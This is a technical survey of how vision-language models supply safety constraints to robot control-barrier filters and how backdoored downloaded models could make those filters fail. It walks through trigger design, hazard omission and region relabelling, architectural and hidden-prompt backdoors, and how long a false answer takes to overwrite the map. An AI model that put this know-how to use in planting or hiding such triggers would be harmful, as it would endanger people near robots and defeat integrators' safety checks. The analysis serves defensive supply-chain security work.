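# Backdoored vision-language models as a supply-chain risk for robot safety constraints

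## How a robot takes its safety rules from a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Most people know these models as chatbots that can describe a photograph, but in the last few years robotics researchers have also used them to set safety rules for robots. A camera on the robot takes a picture of the scene, the model names the things the robot should keep away from, and other software turns those names into limits on the robot's motion. The integrator, the company that assembles the robot and answers for its safety, is unlikely to train such a model itself, because it is far cheaper to download a published one, along with other networks that find objects in an image or estimate how far away they are.

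How much harm a downloaded model with a backdoor could do depends on how the robot uses the model's answer. That step relies on control theory that is older than vision-language models.

### Safety filters, safe sets and barrier functions

The commands that steer a robot towards its goal may come from a path planner, a person with a joystick or another neural network, and some will be dangerous. A safety filter is software between the source of the commands and the motors. It passes harmless commands through unchanged and alters dangerous ones only as much as needed to keep the robot inside a given set of states. A state, written x, is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one instant. For a small wheeled robot, these are its position on the floor and its heading.

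Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, separate two sets that ordinary speech runs together. The constraint set contains every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A safe set is a portion of the constraint set that the robot can stay inside indefinitely, given the motors and brakes it has. A car one metre from a wall at 100 km/h has not hit anything, so it is still in the constraint set, but no braking will help it and it belongs to no safe set. Much of the theory concerns how to get from the first set to the second. The constraint set itself is an input. It encodes what the designer wants, and no theorem in the field checks whether the designer wanted the right thing. (For a slow robot that can simply stop, the two sets nearly coincide, and the rest of this discussion speaks only of the safe set.)

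A barrier function h defines a safe set by giving every state a number that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. For a robot among obstacles, a natural choice for h is the distance to the edge of the nearest forbidden region, with a minus sign when the robot is inside that region.

Suppose the state changes according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f describes how the state drifts by itself and g how the command acts on it. The condition that a command must meet, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set it out, is

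∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves. On the right, α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets the safety margin shrink, but only at a limited rate, which falls to zero as the margin does. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and almost any command passes. On the boundary, h is zero, so the robot may move along the edge or turn back but may not cross. If a gust or a sensor error pushes the robot outside, h is negative and the right side becomes positive, so only commands that move it back toward the safe set meet the condition. Among all the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the command it received. This is a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, that a computer can solve many times a second.

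Ames and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, a robot controlled in this way never leaves the set it started in. They define safety "with respect to the set", so the guarantee depends on the set that somebody supplied. In AEGIS, for example, a vision-language model names the single most critical obstacle on a table, and a barrier function keeps a robot's gripper clear of it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *VLSA* that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle, "assuming accurate safety assessment". If the model names the milk carton when the danger is the glass vase, the proof guarantees only that the gripper will avoid the carton.

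### Why the set now comes from a model

For a long time the narrowness of physical safety filters did little harm, because engineers fixed the constraints in advance and the constraints were geometric, such as keeping half a metre from anything the laser scanner reports. Homes and hospitals are harder because danger there can also depend on context. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) gives the example of handing over a knife, where a physical safety filter cannot infer that the context makes the motion dangerous. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers a robot arm that carries a cup of water over a laptop. No distance sensor will report an obstacle in the empty air above the laptop, and the same path would be harmless if the arm were carrying a dry sponge.

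Nobody can list all such cases in advance, but large models trained on text and images already contain much of the relevant common sense. So the newer systems put a constraint extractor in front of the filter. The extractor combines a vision-language model with a segmentation model that locates things in the image, and together they output the set that the filter protects.

### CORE, step by step

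*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes every step from image to motor command in a system called CORE, short for Contextual Safety Reasoning and Enforcement. CORE is designed for mobile robots that enter a place with no map and no list of rules. The robots get only general guidance in advance, such as an instruction to follow pedestrian social norms.

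In the first step, the vision-language model receives the current camera image and a long fixed prompt every few seconds and answers in text. The prompt lists five kinds of thing to look for: solid obstacles, signs of a hazard, people and anything else that calls for a respectful distance, objects arranged to close off an area, and surfaces meant for travel. It also defines four operators for describing regions. ON(class) is for surfaces, so ON(floor) is the usual safe region indoors. NEAR(class) marks a solid object as a collision risk. AROUND(class) covers the vicinity of something, such as a person or a wet floor sign. BETWEEN(class) covers the gaps in a row of things, such as traffic cones across an aisle. An operator applied to a class makes a predicate. The model's answer contains a short justification, the classes it has found, and two lists of predicates, one for safe regions and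 one for unsafe regions. For a hospital corridor with a wet floor sign, a correct answer has ON(floor) in the first list and AROUND(wet floor sign) in the second.

Next comes grounding, which means turning a named hazard or surface into pixels and then into places in the robot's map. An open-vocabulary segmentation model, a network that accepts a word or phrase and marks the matching pixels, finds each class in the image. Simple image operations do the rest. ON and NEAR keep the pixels of the thing itself, AROUND swells that patch outwards with a kernel 50 pixels in size, and BETWEEN takes the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the cones. Call the resulting safe regions A₁, A₂ and so on, and the unsafe ones B₁, B₂ and so on. Then

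image safe set = (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …) ∖ (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …)

that is, everything in at least one safe region, minus everything in any unsafe region. It follows that a cupboard which appears in neither list stays out of bounds, since it lies in no safe region. The unsafe list matters most where it overlaps a safe region. The tiles around a wet floor sign are floor like any other, and only the predicate AROUND(wet floor sign) takes them out.

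A pixel together with its depth fixes a point in space, so CORE can now carry the labels over from the picture to the ground. It discards points closer than 3 metres, because nearby objects block the camera's view and make the model's answers worse, and points beyond 7 metres, where depth estimates degrade. The labels for the floor just ahead of the robot therefore always date from a moment when the robot stood further off. The remaining points drop into a floor grid with cells 0.2 metres wide, and for each cell CORE keeps a count of safe points and a count of unsafe ones. The estimated probability that a position is safe is

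n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

Cells that score at least 0.5 make up the safe set, and h(x) is the signed distance to the edge of that set, positive inside and negative outside. Counting this way reduces the effect of an isolated bad image, but not of a mistake that recurs in most images of the same spot.

The last step is the filter described above, with α(h) = 0.25h, so a robot one metre from the edge may approach it at no more than 0.25 metres per second. The filter takes about 0.04 seconds per cycle, while the vision-language model takes about 4.4 seconds and grounding about 0.75, so the robot corrects its commands many times between map updates. For the guarantee to carry over, Ravichandran and colleagues have to assume that no update to h marks the robot's current position as unsafe. In practice, the perception steps must find each unsafe region before the robot enters it. Because perception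 sometimes misses hazards, they add a probabilistic guarantee that relies on the measured rate at which the model detects them.

Three of the trained networks in this chain come from outside developers. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, writes the predicates. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, alter them and publish the result. Ravichandran and colleagues ran it at 4 bits, rounding the parameters so that the model fits into about 20 gigabytes of memory, and served it through Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. SAM 3, from Meta, does the segmentation. Depth Anything 3, from ByteDance, was used only in the runs on a real robot, whose own depth readings were sparse and noisy. The rest of the system is ordinary code. An error in any of the three networks alters h, and no later step checks h against a second source.

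### How well CORE works when nobody has tampered with it

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE on twelve tasks in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential street, running each task five times for a total of 60 trials. In the six unsafe tasks, the ordinary controller headed for a goal that broke an unstated rule by taking the robot past a line of cones, up to a working forklift, through the area marked by a wet floor sign, close to a person, over a kerb or across the grass. A trial succeeded if the filter prevented the violation in an unsafe task or did not get in the way in a safe one. They ran the same trials with three alternatives. One had the correct rules from the start. Another replaced the vision-language model with a language model that wrote the rules without images before the robot set off. The third was an obstacle-avoidance filter that used only geometry.

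| Source of the safe set | All trials | Safe tasks | Unsafe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 98.3% | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 95.0% | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules written without images | 55.0% | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Geometry only | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |

The geometric filter prevented none of the unsafe tasks, which is the best argument for including the vision-language model. An integrator who distrusts the downloaded model cannot remove it without losing the safe behaviour.

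Two of CORE's three failures came from wrong rules and one from grounding. The filter caused no failures under any of the four methods. In both cases of wrong rules, the model left out the constraint when it was needed and supplied it in later answers, too late to stop the robot. In one failure, in the hospital corridor, the model listed a bin and a table as obstacles, marked the floor as safe, and did not mention a wet floor sign in plain view in the image. It got the sign right in the other four runs of that task.

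A separate test evaluated the model without the robot on 100 images from the same environments. Gemma 3 27B gave correct safe predicates 91% of the time and correct unsafe ones 85% of the time. The robot did better than 85% on the unsafe tasks, presumably because it takes several pictures of a hazard as it approaches. Other models did worse: Gemma 3 12B scored 83% and 67%, and Qwen3-VL 30B scored 77% and 73% while taking 26.6 seconds per image. When the prompt no longer asked for a written justification, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on safe predicates fell from 91% to 61%.

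On a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 trials, and the geometric filter again prevented nothing. Most of the real-world failures came from grounding, where constraints were put in the wrong place or the segmentation confused one thing with another. These tests are small and cover few distinct tasks, and Gemma 3 is no longer a strong model. Still, they suggest that an unaltered model gets the unsafe regions wrong in about one image in seven, and anyone looking for tampering would have to distinguish it from these ordinary errors.

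### Other ways to get the constraints

In some designs, a person identifies the hazard instead of a model. In the system described in *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), the user speaks or types a rule, for instance that the robot should not go under the standing desk. GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's servers, fills in a template with the object, the buffer distance and any speed limit. It did so correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. Two openly published segmentation networks then find the object, and a filter enforces the rule by simulating possible trajectories a short way ahead. Since the user chose the hazards, they would have a chance to notice if a tampered language model left out the desk. The segmentation networks could still fail to find it, and Feng and colleagues list missed detections among the errors that lead to incorrect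 safe sets.

A second family of methods uses the vision-language model during training, to label examples as failures or not. The safety filter, itself a neural network, then learns from those labels. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, labelled 1,300 recorded robot trajectories by hand in about two and a half hours, and suggested that vision-language models could do this instead. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes a system in which a model does so, scoring scenes for collision risk, hazardous proximity and room to manoeuvre. It is doubtful that current models are accurate enough. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tested eleven of them on 500 images from simulated manipulation tasks. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4% of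 the failures, and two models labelled none of the images as failures. Tabbara and colleagues trained their own filter on labels from the simulator instead. If a filter were trained on labels from a tampered model, the damage would presumably remain in the filter's weights even after that model was removed.

The third family works with pairs of objects, which suits robot arms. Brunke and colleagues ask a language model which spatial relations are unsafe given what the arm is holding. For a cup of water, the unsafe relations include "laptop, above", so a barrier function keeps the cup out of the space above the laptop. Across 40 recorded motions, their filter allowed no violations, while a purely geometric filter left the arm in violation about 65% of the time when it held a cup of water among books. However, they counted only violations of the constraints that the language model had produced,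 so a hazard missing from the model's list could not have counted against the filter.

*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea with a model that is given the scene and the task together. The model either rejects the task, as with a metal cup bound for the microwave, or names a pair of objects and a relation to avoid. SAM 3 and a depth camera locate the pair, and the software builds a smooth three-dimensional risk field that steers the arm around the danger. In simulation, the arm finished its task without entering a hazardous region in 81.4% of runs, against 51.7% for plain obstacle avoidance. This system also used GPT-4o, although in the paper's own comparison GPT-6 missed half as many hazards at 4.4 times the cost. Across these pair-based and spoken-rule systems, the model that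 names the hazard is sometimes a hosted service and sometimes a downloaded file, but the network that locates the hazard in the image is always one that anybody can download.

These studies used trusted copies of Gemma 3 or SAM 3, and the errors they report are the ordinary errors of imperfect models. An integrator who downloads a copy from a public site, perhaps one that a third party has compressed or retrained, cannot assume that nobody has tampered with it. It may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, such as a particular object in front of the camera. The integrator needs to know what the robot would do under that condition and whether the backdoor could be found beforehand.

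## What a backdoor is and what it is not

A model that overlooks a wet floor sign, as Gemma 3 once did in CORE's tests, may have made an ordinary mistake or may contain a backdoor. The two failures look the same on a single image, so a useful definition of a backdoor has to cover how the model behaves across many images and how the failure was introduced.

### The definition

Let f be the honest model, the one the integrator believes they have downloaded, and f′ the copy they actually have. An input x is a camera image together with the text prompt. The trigger is a condition that an input either meets, written P(x) = 1, or does not meet, written P(x) = 0. The copy contains a backdoor if somebody deliberately and secretly arranged that

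f′(x) = f(x) when P(x) = 0

f′(x) = t(x) when P(x) = 1

where t(x) is an answer that this person chose and that differs from the honest one. For a robot that uses CORE, P(x) might be 1 whenever a green toolbox is in view, and t(x) might be the honest answer with AROUND(wet floor sign) missing from the unsafe list.

The first equation is too strict as written, because a vision-language model can word its answer differently each time and any retraining changes some answers. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Collapse*, study robot arms and allow the tampered system to depart from the intended actions in a small share σ of ordinary cases. They require it to take the attacker's chosen actions in a large share γ of triggered cases, but they don't fix a value for σ or γ. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, require only that average performance on ordinary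 inputs stay about the same. This condition is weaker because two models can both score 85% and fail on different images.

The second equation needs care when the attacker's chosen answer leaves something out. *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) defines a backdoor in a vision-language model by the text it adds, a passage of the attacker's choosing somewhere in the answer. Many earlier attacks inserted fixed sentences, and a filter that removes out-of-place words cut the success rate of one of them from 98.2% to 1.8%. Such a filter doesn't help when an attack omits a hazard from a list, because there are no added words to remove.

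P(x) can also be much narrower than "the toolbox is in view". TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, spent several years testing ways to find backdoors, which it called trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme's test teams built image models whose triggers worked only on one class of object, only in one part of the picture or only in one colour. One object detector found every zebra in a photograph except the one with a patch on it. A tester who guessed the right trigger object but put it in the wrong place might see nothing unusual.

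### Three rates

Clean performance is the model's score on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. For models that locate objects, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) counts a missed detection or a wrong mask as a success if that is what the attacker wanted. The false triggering rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the hidden behaviour appears.

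Suppose an integrator has 1,000 images that all show a wet floor sign, 200 of which also show a green toolbox. The integrator runs them through a clean copy and a tampered copy of the same model.

| Images | Honest copy leaves out the sign | Tampered copy leaves out the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 800 without the toolbox | 112 (14%) | 120 (15%) |
| 200 with the toolbox | 30 (15%) | 190 (95%) |

The tampered copy has a clean performance of 85%, one point below the honest copy, and an attack success rate of 95%. The honest copy also leaves out the sign in 15% of the toolbox images, so the backdoor accounts for only 80 of those 95 points. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) recommends comparing the tampered and honest models on the same triggered inputs, because the attack success rate alone includes mistakes the honest model also makes.

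The false triggering rate is harder to determine from the table. Every omission in the first row might be a false trigger or an ordinary mistake, since both result in a missing hazard. The integrator can conclude only that the rate is at most 15% and probably nearer 1%. Testing with objects that resemble the trigger is more informative. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), the trigger for one classifier was a fake beard. The classifier scored 99.9% on clean inputs, yet look-alike objects set off the backdoor in 50.8% of cases. An attacker cannot foresee every look-alike, so a tester has some chance of finding the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger.

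### Where the idea comes from

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack in roughly this form and already treated it as a supply-chain problem. In its scenario, a user pays somebody else to train a network, or downloads one, and accepts it if it scores well enough on images the user has held back. The main example was a detector for US traffic signs. The tampered networks read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign more than 90% of the time when it had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note on it. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the untampered network, so they would have passed the user's check. A user who scored each class separately might have noticed that one network's accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs had fallen from 88.3% to 76.3%. Gu and colleagues also looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular place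 to download networks, and found 22 entries with no checksum for verifying the download.

### Blind spots that nobody planned

A model can learn a shortcut from skewed data. If most of its training pictures of cows include grass, it may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Some of these shortcuts behave much like triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of models trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, which can answer "tennis ball" when a small tennis ball is added to a picture of something else. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports counterparts of most known planted backdoors in networks trained normally on clean data.

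An accidental blind spot can satisfy both equations, and it differs from a backdoor only in that nobody planted it. The trigger alone does not reliably show which of the two a model has. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which looks for accidental triggers in models that read program code, points out that these come from features already present in the training data, whereas planted triggers need not correspond to anything natural. But a planted trigger can be natural too. Khaddaj and colleagues added hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, and the resulting model leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger cannot be told apart from any other feature, so every detection method relies on some such assumption. They analyse how to find planted examples in a training set, and an integrator who has only the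 finished model has less to work with.

Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detectors often raised false alarms over ordinary misclassifications, and that the teams had to design filters to remove these alarms.

Testing with the right object in view would find either kind of failure. To help trace the failure's origin, the integrator can run the same images through the original developer's release. If only the downloaded copy fails, the fault arose after release, though possibly from careless compression rather than sabotage. If both fail, the blind spot is either accidental or planted by the developer, and behavioural tests alone cannot show which.

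### Images that fool an untampered model

A carefully computed sticker can make a network that nobody has tampered with misread a sign. Gu and colleagues call such cases "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker has to search for a pattern that exploits the existing network, and that pattern may be conspicuous. An attacker who plants a backdoor instead trains the network to respond to whatever object they choose. Surveys of robot security such as *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also distinguish altered inputs from altered models.

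The sticker attack is deliberate and the attacker chooses when it happens, but nobody has changed the model, so f′ and f are the same. The integrator can again check by showing the image to an honest copy, which a computed sticker should also fool. Gu and colleagues made a similar comparison with a plain yellow square. The square lowered the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, so it caused some errors as an ordinary obstruction, but a tampered network's accuracy on the same signs was 1.3%.

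Better resistance to adversarial images would not remove a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can add one even to a model that is otherwise resistant to adversarial inputs. Unlike a natural weakness, which anyone can exploit, the backdoors it constructs work only for those who hold a secret key.

### Malicious code, altered architecture and hidden prompts

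Malicious code that runs when somebody loads a model file is deliberate and hidden, but it is not a backdoor in the sense used here. The code runs whatever the camera later shows, and the model's answers may be correct throughout. Scanners look for such code before the file is opened, but they cannot rule out a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers and contain no code to find.

The distinction is less clear when the code is part of the model. Most definitions assume the attacker works through training. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines backdoor attacks as training-time attacks, and Gu and colleagues assumed that the user dictates the network's architecture, meaning the layout of its computations. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, dropped that assumption and put the trigger logic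 in the architecture, where it survives complete retraining. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers reset every weight and retrained the network on clean images. The architectural backdoor kept a 96.2% success rate, while a BadNets-style backdoor fell below 2%.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, July 2026) extended this to vision-language models. A few added lines of code shift the model's internal state when a certain word appears in the text, and otherwise add almost nothing to it. When the word was present, both tested models, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA, judged every harmful image in the test sets harmless. Accuracy without the word did not change, as expected, because the tampered model then does almost exactly the same arithmetic as the untampered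 one.

This counts as a backdoor because the robot runs weights and code together and the definition concerns their output, though someone who takes "the model" to mean only the learned weights would disagree. Because the trigger is a word, it is less dangerous to a system like CORE, where the integrator writes a fixed prompt. The word would either always be in the prompt, in which case the first test would expose the backdoor, or never be there. A robot that accepts spoken rules from its users is more exposed.

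Reading a model's code is a poor way to find a backdoor. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and tampered versions of two model files and 15 minutes to say which they preferred. Eight preferred the tampered version of one file, ten preferred the tampered version of the other, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them that a backdoor might be present and gave them five more minutes, and one person found one of the two backdoors. The study is small, but the task was easier than a real audit because the reviewers already had the right files. Automatically comparing the code with the original developer's version should work better, because it flags every added line whether or not anybody understands it.

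Briglia and colleagues also built a detector that learns how a model's internal state normally changes from layer to layer and flags unusual changes. On one model, it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs and raised false alarms on 9.9% of clean ones. On Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and raised false alarms on 2.6% of clean ones. At CORE's pace of about 4.4 seconds per answer, a 2.6% rate would mean a false alarm roughly every three minutes. The detector works only if the trigger appears while it is running, and Briglia and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about it could weaken the signal it relies on.

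A backdoor can sit outside every model the integrator would think to inspect. In the robot arms that Wang and colleagues attacked, a language model plans the task and a vision-language model finds the objects. Their attack, TrojanRobot, first posted in 2024, inserts a component between the two. When this component detects a trigger object, it changes the object names passed along. In the stronger versions, the component is a general-purpose vision-language model with a hidden prompt, so the attack alters no weights. In simulation, these versions produced the attacker's chosen action in 86% to 90% of triggered runs on average. On a real arm the figure was 35% to 56%, and tasks without a trigger succeeded 50% to 59% of the time, against 59% for the untampered system. The trigger was also imprecise, because GPT-4o mistook a blue bin and a blue umbrella for the "blue block" meant to trigger the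 attack.

TrojanRobot meets the definition if f is the whole pipeline, but not if f is any single model in it. An integrator who inspected the planner and the vision model would find nothing wrong with either. To find the backdoor, the integrator would have to list every component and prompt in the delivered software, or compare the text that leaves the planner with the text that reaches the vision model. The attack requires an untrusted party to assemble the pipeline, so an integrator who builds it from separate parts is at less risk than one who buys a finished perception package.

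### Exclusions that the supplier admits to

Suppose a supplier documents that its model does not report glass doors. The supplier chose both the behaviour and the condition that triggers it, but the behaviour is not secret, so it is not a backdoor. An integrator can read about it and add another sensor for glass. The definition therefore needs the word "secretly", though secrecy depends on who has been told. If a third party republishes the model without that documentation, the integrator faces a hidden omission that nobody meant to hide. The documentation can also understate what the model omits, so it is worth testing whether it leaves out the glass partitions beside the doors too.

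### Whether intent matters

A robot that drives through a wet patch and hits somebody does the same harm whether its model had an accidental blind spot or a backdoor, so a safety engineer can ignore intent when assessing a single accident. But the engineer has to consider intent when using individual failures to estimate how often the model misses hazards.

An error rate measured on test images predicts the error rate in use only if the two sets of images are alike. With accidental blind spots that is often a fair approximation, because whatever sets them off turns up about as often in the building as in pictures taken there. If a share p of images contains the trigger, e is the error rate without it and a the error rate with it, the overall rate is

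(1 − p)e + pa

In the invented example, the error rate is 15% without the trigger (e) and 95% with it (a). If a green toolbox appears in one image in 10,000, the overall rate is 15.008%, which no practical test would distinguish from 15%. But the person who chose the toolbox can carry one into the corridor when and where an omission would do the most harm, and there p is 1 and the error rate is 95%. The measured average was correct, but it puts no limit on the error rate in that corridor. CORE's probabilistic guarantee has the same weakness because it depends on a measured detection rate. A backdoor's author can also study the standard tests and pick a trigger that none of them contains, whereas the trigger for an accidental flaw would be missing from them only by luck.

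The objection is partly right, because an adversary can exploit a blind spot that nobody planted, as the tennis ball shows. Somebody who learned that a model without a backdoor misses signs next to floor polishers could park a floor polisher by the sign. An integrator who finds an omission that reliably follows some object should therefore assume that an adversary could use it, wherever it came from. The origin still matters for deciding what to do next. If the cause was skewed data, more training on pictures of that object may fix the omission, and the integrator has no new reason to distrust the supplier. If somebody planted it, the model may have other triggers, since TrojAI's test models had up to four each, and every other file from the same source becomes suspect.

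## Omitting a hazard and relabelling a region as safe

The safety filter receives only the safe set from the constraint extractor, so a backdoor in the extractor can hurt somebody only through that set. Two kinds of error make the set too large. In a hazard omission, the model fails to name a hazard that it names when the trigger is absent, as with the wet floor sign and the green toolbox. In a region relabelling, the model or its segmentation network marks a dangerous region as a safe class, for instance by labelling the pixels of a pallet as floor.

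*ODPure* (2026) makes a similar distinction for object detectors, separating backdoors that make a detector miss an object from those that make it mislabel an object it has located correctly. It also describes backdoors that produce ghost objects, which on a robot would mostly cause needless stops and detours. The distinction between omission and relabelling is harder to make in segmentation, because a network that gives every pixel exactly one label can omit an object only by giving its pixels another label. The earlier attacks that *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reviews do this by labelling objects as background. CORE builds a separate set of pixels for each predicate, so a pixel can belong to several sets or to none, and omission and relabelling have different effects.

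### Where each failure enters the pipeline

The text that CORE's vision-language model writes can contain either failure. An omission leaves the hazard out of the list of classes and its predicate out of the unsafe list. Misnaming the hazard has the same effect. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on vision-language models, includes a model that calls a car a banana when the trigger is present. If CORE's model wrote "banana" instead of "wet floor sign", the segmentation model would search the corridor for bananas and find none, and AROUND would have nothing to enlarge. A relabelling adds an entry, such as ON(grass), to the list of safe regions.

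The model can also name the hazard correctly but attach the wrong operator. NEAR(wet floor sign) covers only the sign itself and omits the buffer that AROUND would add, yet an engineer who searches the logs for "wet floor sign" will still find the phrase. CORE's prompt allows BETWEEN in either the safe or the unsafe list, so the model has to judge from the arrangement of objects. A row of cones across an aisle closes the aisle, but a gap between two posts may be an entrance. A mistake or a trigger could put the closed aisle on the safe list.

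Even a correct answer can fail at the segmentation step. If SAM 3 returns an empty mask for the sign, the hazard is omitted even though the text is correct. If its mask for "floor" spreads over a pallet, the unsafe list still gives some protection, because CORE's prompt tells the model to list NEAR for every solid object and unsafe regions override safe ones. The pallet is marked safe only if the floor mask covers its pixels and either the pallet's own mask misses them or the model never listed the pallet.

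### What an omission opens and what it leaves closed

Under CORE's set equation, an object that lies in no safe region stays out of bounds even if the model omits it. If the model omits the wet floor sign, the sign therefore remains an obstacle, but the floor beside it is classed as safe, because only AROUND(wet floor sign) excluded it.

The same reasoning applies to the six unsafe tasks on which Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE. They did not run the cases in the last column, whose outcomes follow from the equation.

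| The robot heads | What keeps it out | If the model omits the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| past a line of cones | BETWEEN(cones) | The aisle opens; the cones stay obstacles |
| up to a working forklift | AROUND(forklift) | The clearance goes; the forklift stays an obstacle |
| into the area of a wet floor sign | AROUND(sign) | The floor opens; the sign stays an obstacle |
| close to a person | AROUND(person) | The clearance goes; the person stays an obstacle |
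| over a kerb | The kerb is in no safe region | Still closed |
| across the grass | The grass is in no safe region | Still closed |

Omitting the hazard is enough to defeat the filter in four of the six tasks. Omitting the grass has no effect, because the filter treats it as safe only if the model lists it as a surface for travel or the pavement mask spreads over it. The result for the kerb is less certain than the table suggests, because the kerb is narrow. With map cells 0.2 metres wide, a few kerb pixels could share a cell with many pavement pixels, and the cell would be labelled as pavement.

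Omission is therefore most harmful when the hazard has no shape of its own. A wet floor has the same shape as a dry one, and a closed aisle is ordinary floor with cones on it. In Brunke and colleagues' robot arm system, if the language model omits the relation "laptop, above", the arm still treats the laptop as a solid obstacle but may carry a cup of water over it. The model also decides whether the gripper may rotate freely, so one wrong word would let the arm tilt a full cup.

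Only a small area of floor is at stake in CORE. AROUND's 50-pixel kernel extends the sign's outline by about 25 pixels each way. At the simulated camera's focal length, that is roughly 0.3 metres on each side when the robot is 3 metres from the sign, and 0.6 metres when it is 7 metres away. The real puddle may be larger, so even a correct answer might cover only part of it.

Some other systems start from the opposite default, so an omission does more harm. In the system of Feng and colleagues, the robot may go anywhere unless the laser scanner reports an obstacle or a spoken rule forbids the place. If the perception step fails to find a swimming pool, the robot is free to enter it. CORE would keep the robot out, since water is not floor. Feng and colleagues also tested a filter with no language rules, which gives an idea of how the robot behaves when every rule is missing. The robot stayed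 off rugs, clothes, plant corners and the pool in 25% of trials, against 100% with the rules in force. It kept the required margin from cars and chairs in 0% of trials. It avoided driving beneath things in 80%, presumably because the shortest path often did not lead under the table.

A model can do less harm if its only task is to adjust how cautiously the robot moves. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) describes such a system. The robot detects obstacles from geometry, and the model's score changes how much room the robot leaves around them. In the paper's test, the robot left about 0.4 metres more room around a person than around an object of the same shape, so a wrong score could remove roughly that much clearance.

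### The filter along a line

In a one-dimensional example, a robot drives straight towards the buffer around a wet floor sign that stands just off its path. The only other boundary ahead is the end of the corridor. With CORE's α(h) = 0.25h, the robot may approach the nearest boundary at no more than 0.25h metres per second.

Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the buffer and the planner commands 1 metre per second. With a correct map, h is 2, the cap is 0.5 metres per second, and the filter halves the command. If the planner keeps pushing forward, the distance shrinks as

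h(t) = 2e^(−0.25t)

After ten seconds the robot is still 16 centimetres short of the buffer, and it never enters.

If the buffer is left out of the map, the next boundary is the end of the corridor, 8 metres away, so h is 8 and the cap is 2 metres per second. The command of 1 metre per second passes unchanged, and the robot enters the buffer two seconds later. The filter doesn't alter the command until h falls to 4, when the cap equals the commanded speed (0.25 × 4 = 1). By then the robot is 2 metres past the edge, so it has probably driven through the whole buffer.

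CORE's robot moved at no more than 0.35 metres per second. At that speed, with a correct map, the filter begins to slow it 1.4 metres from the buffer. Moving this slowly gives the robot a little more time, but if the map omits the buffer, the robot still enters that area at full speed.

The two failures have different effects when a solid obstacle, such as a pallet, is on the line 2 metres ahead. If the model only fails to mention it, the pallet still lies outside every safe region, so h stays at 2 and the speed cap stays at 0.5 metres per second. If the floor mask covers the pallet and no unsafe region does, h rises to 8 and the robot drives into the pallet at 1 metre per second, unless a bumper or a laser scanner stops it.

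A correct answer may have no effect if it arrives when the robot is already at the edge of the buffer, because it updates only floor at least 3 metres away.

### How long the map resists a false answer

CORE's map counts the safe and unsafe points in each cell, and a cell becomes safe once it has at least as many safe points as unsafe ones. A hazard that the robot has already seen therefore stays on the map after the first false answer.

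A cell that has collected 60 unsafe points before the trigger comes into view is relabelled safe after 60 false safe points, which takes four images if each adds 15 points to the cell. Gemma 3 27B needed 4.1 seconds per answer when Ravichandran and colleagues compared models, so relabelling would take about 16 seconds. It would take closer to 20 seconds with the full system's slower timings and the grounding step included.

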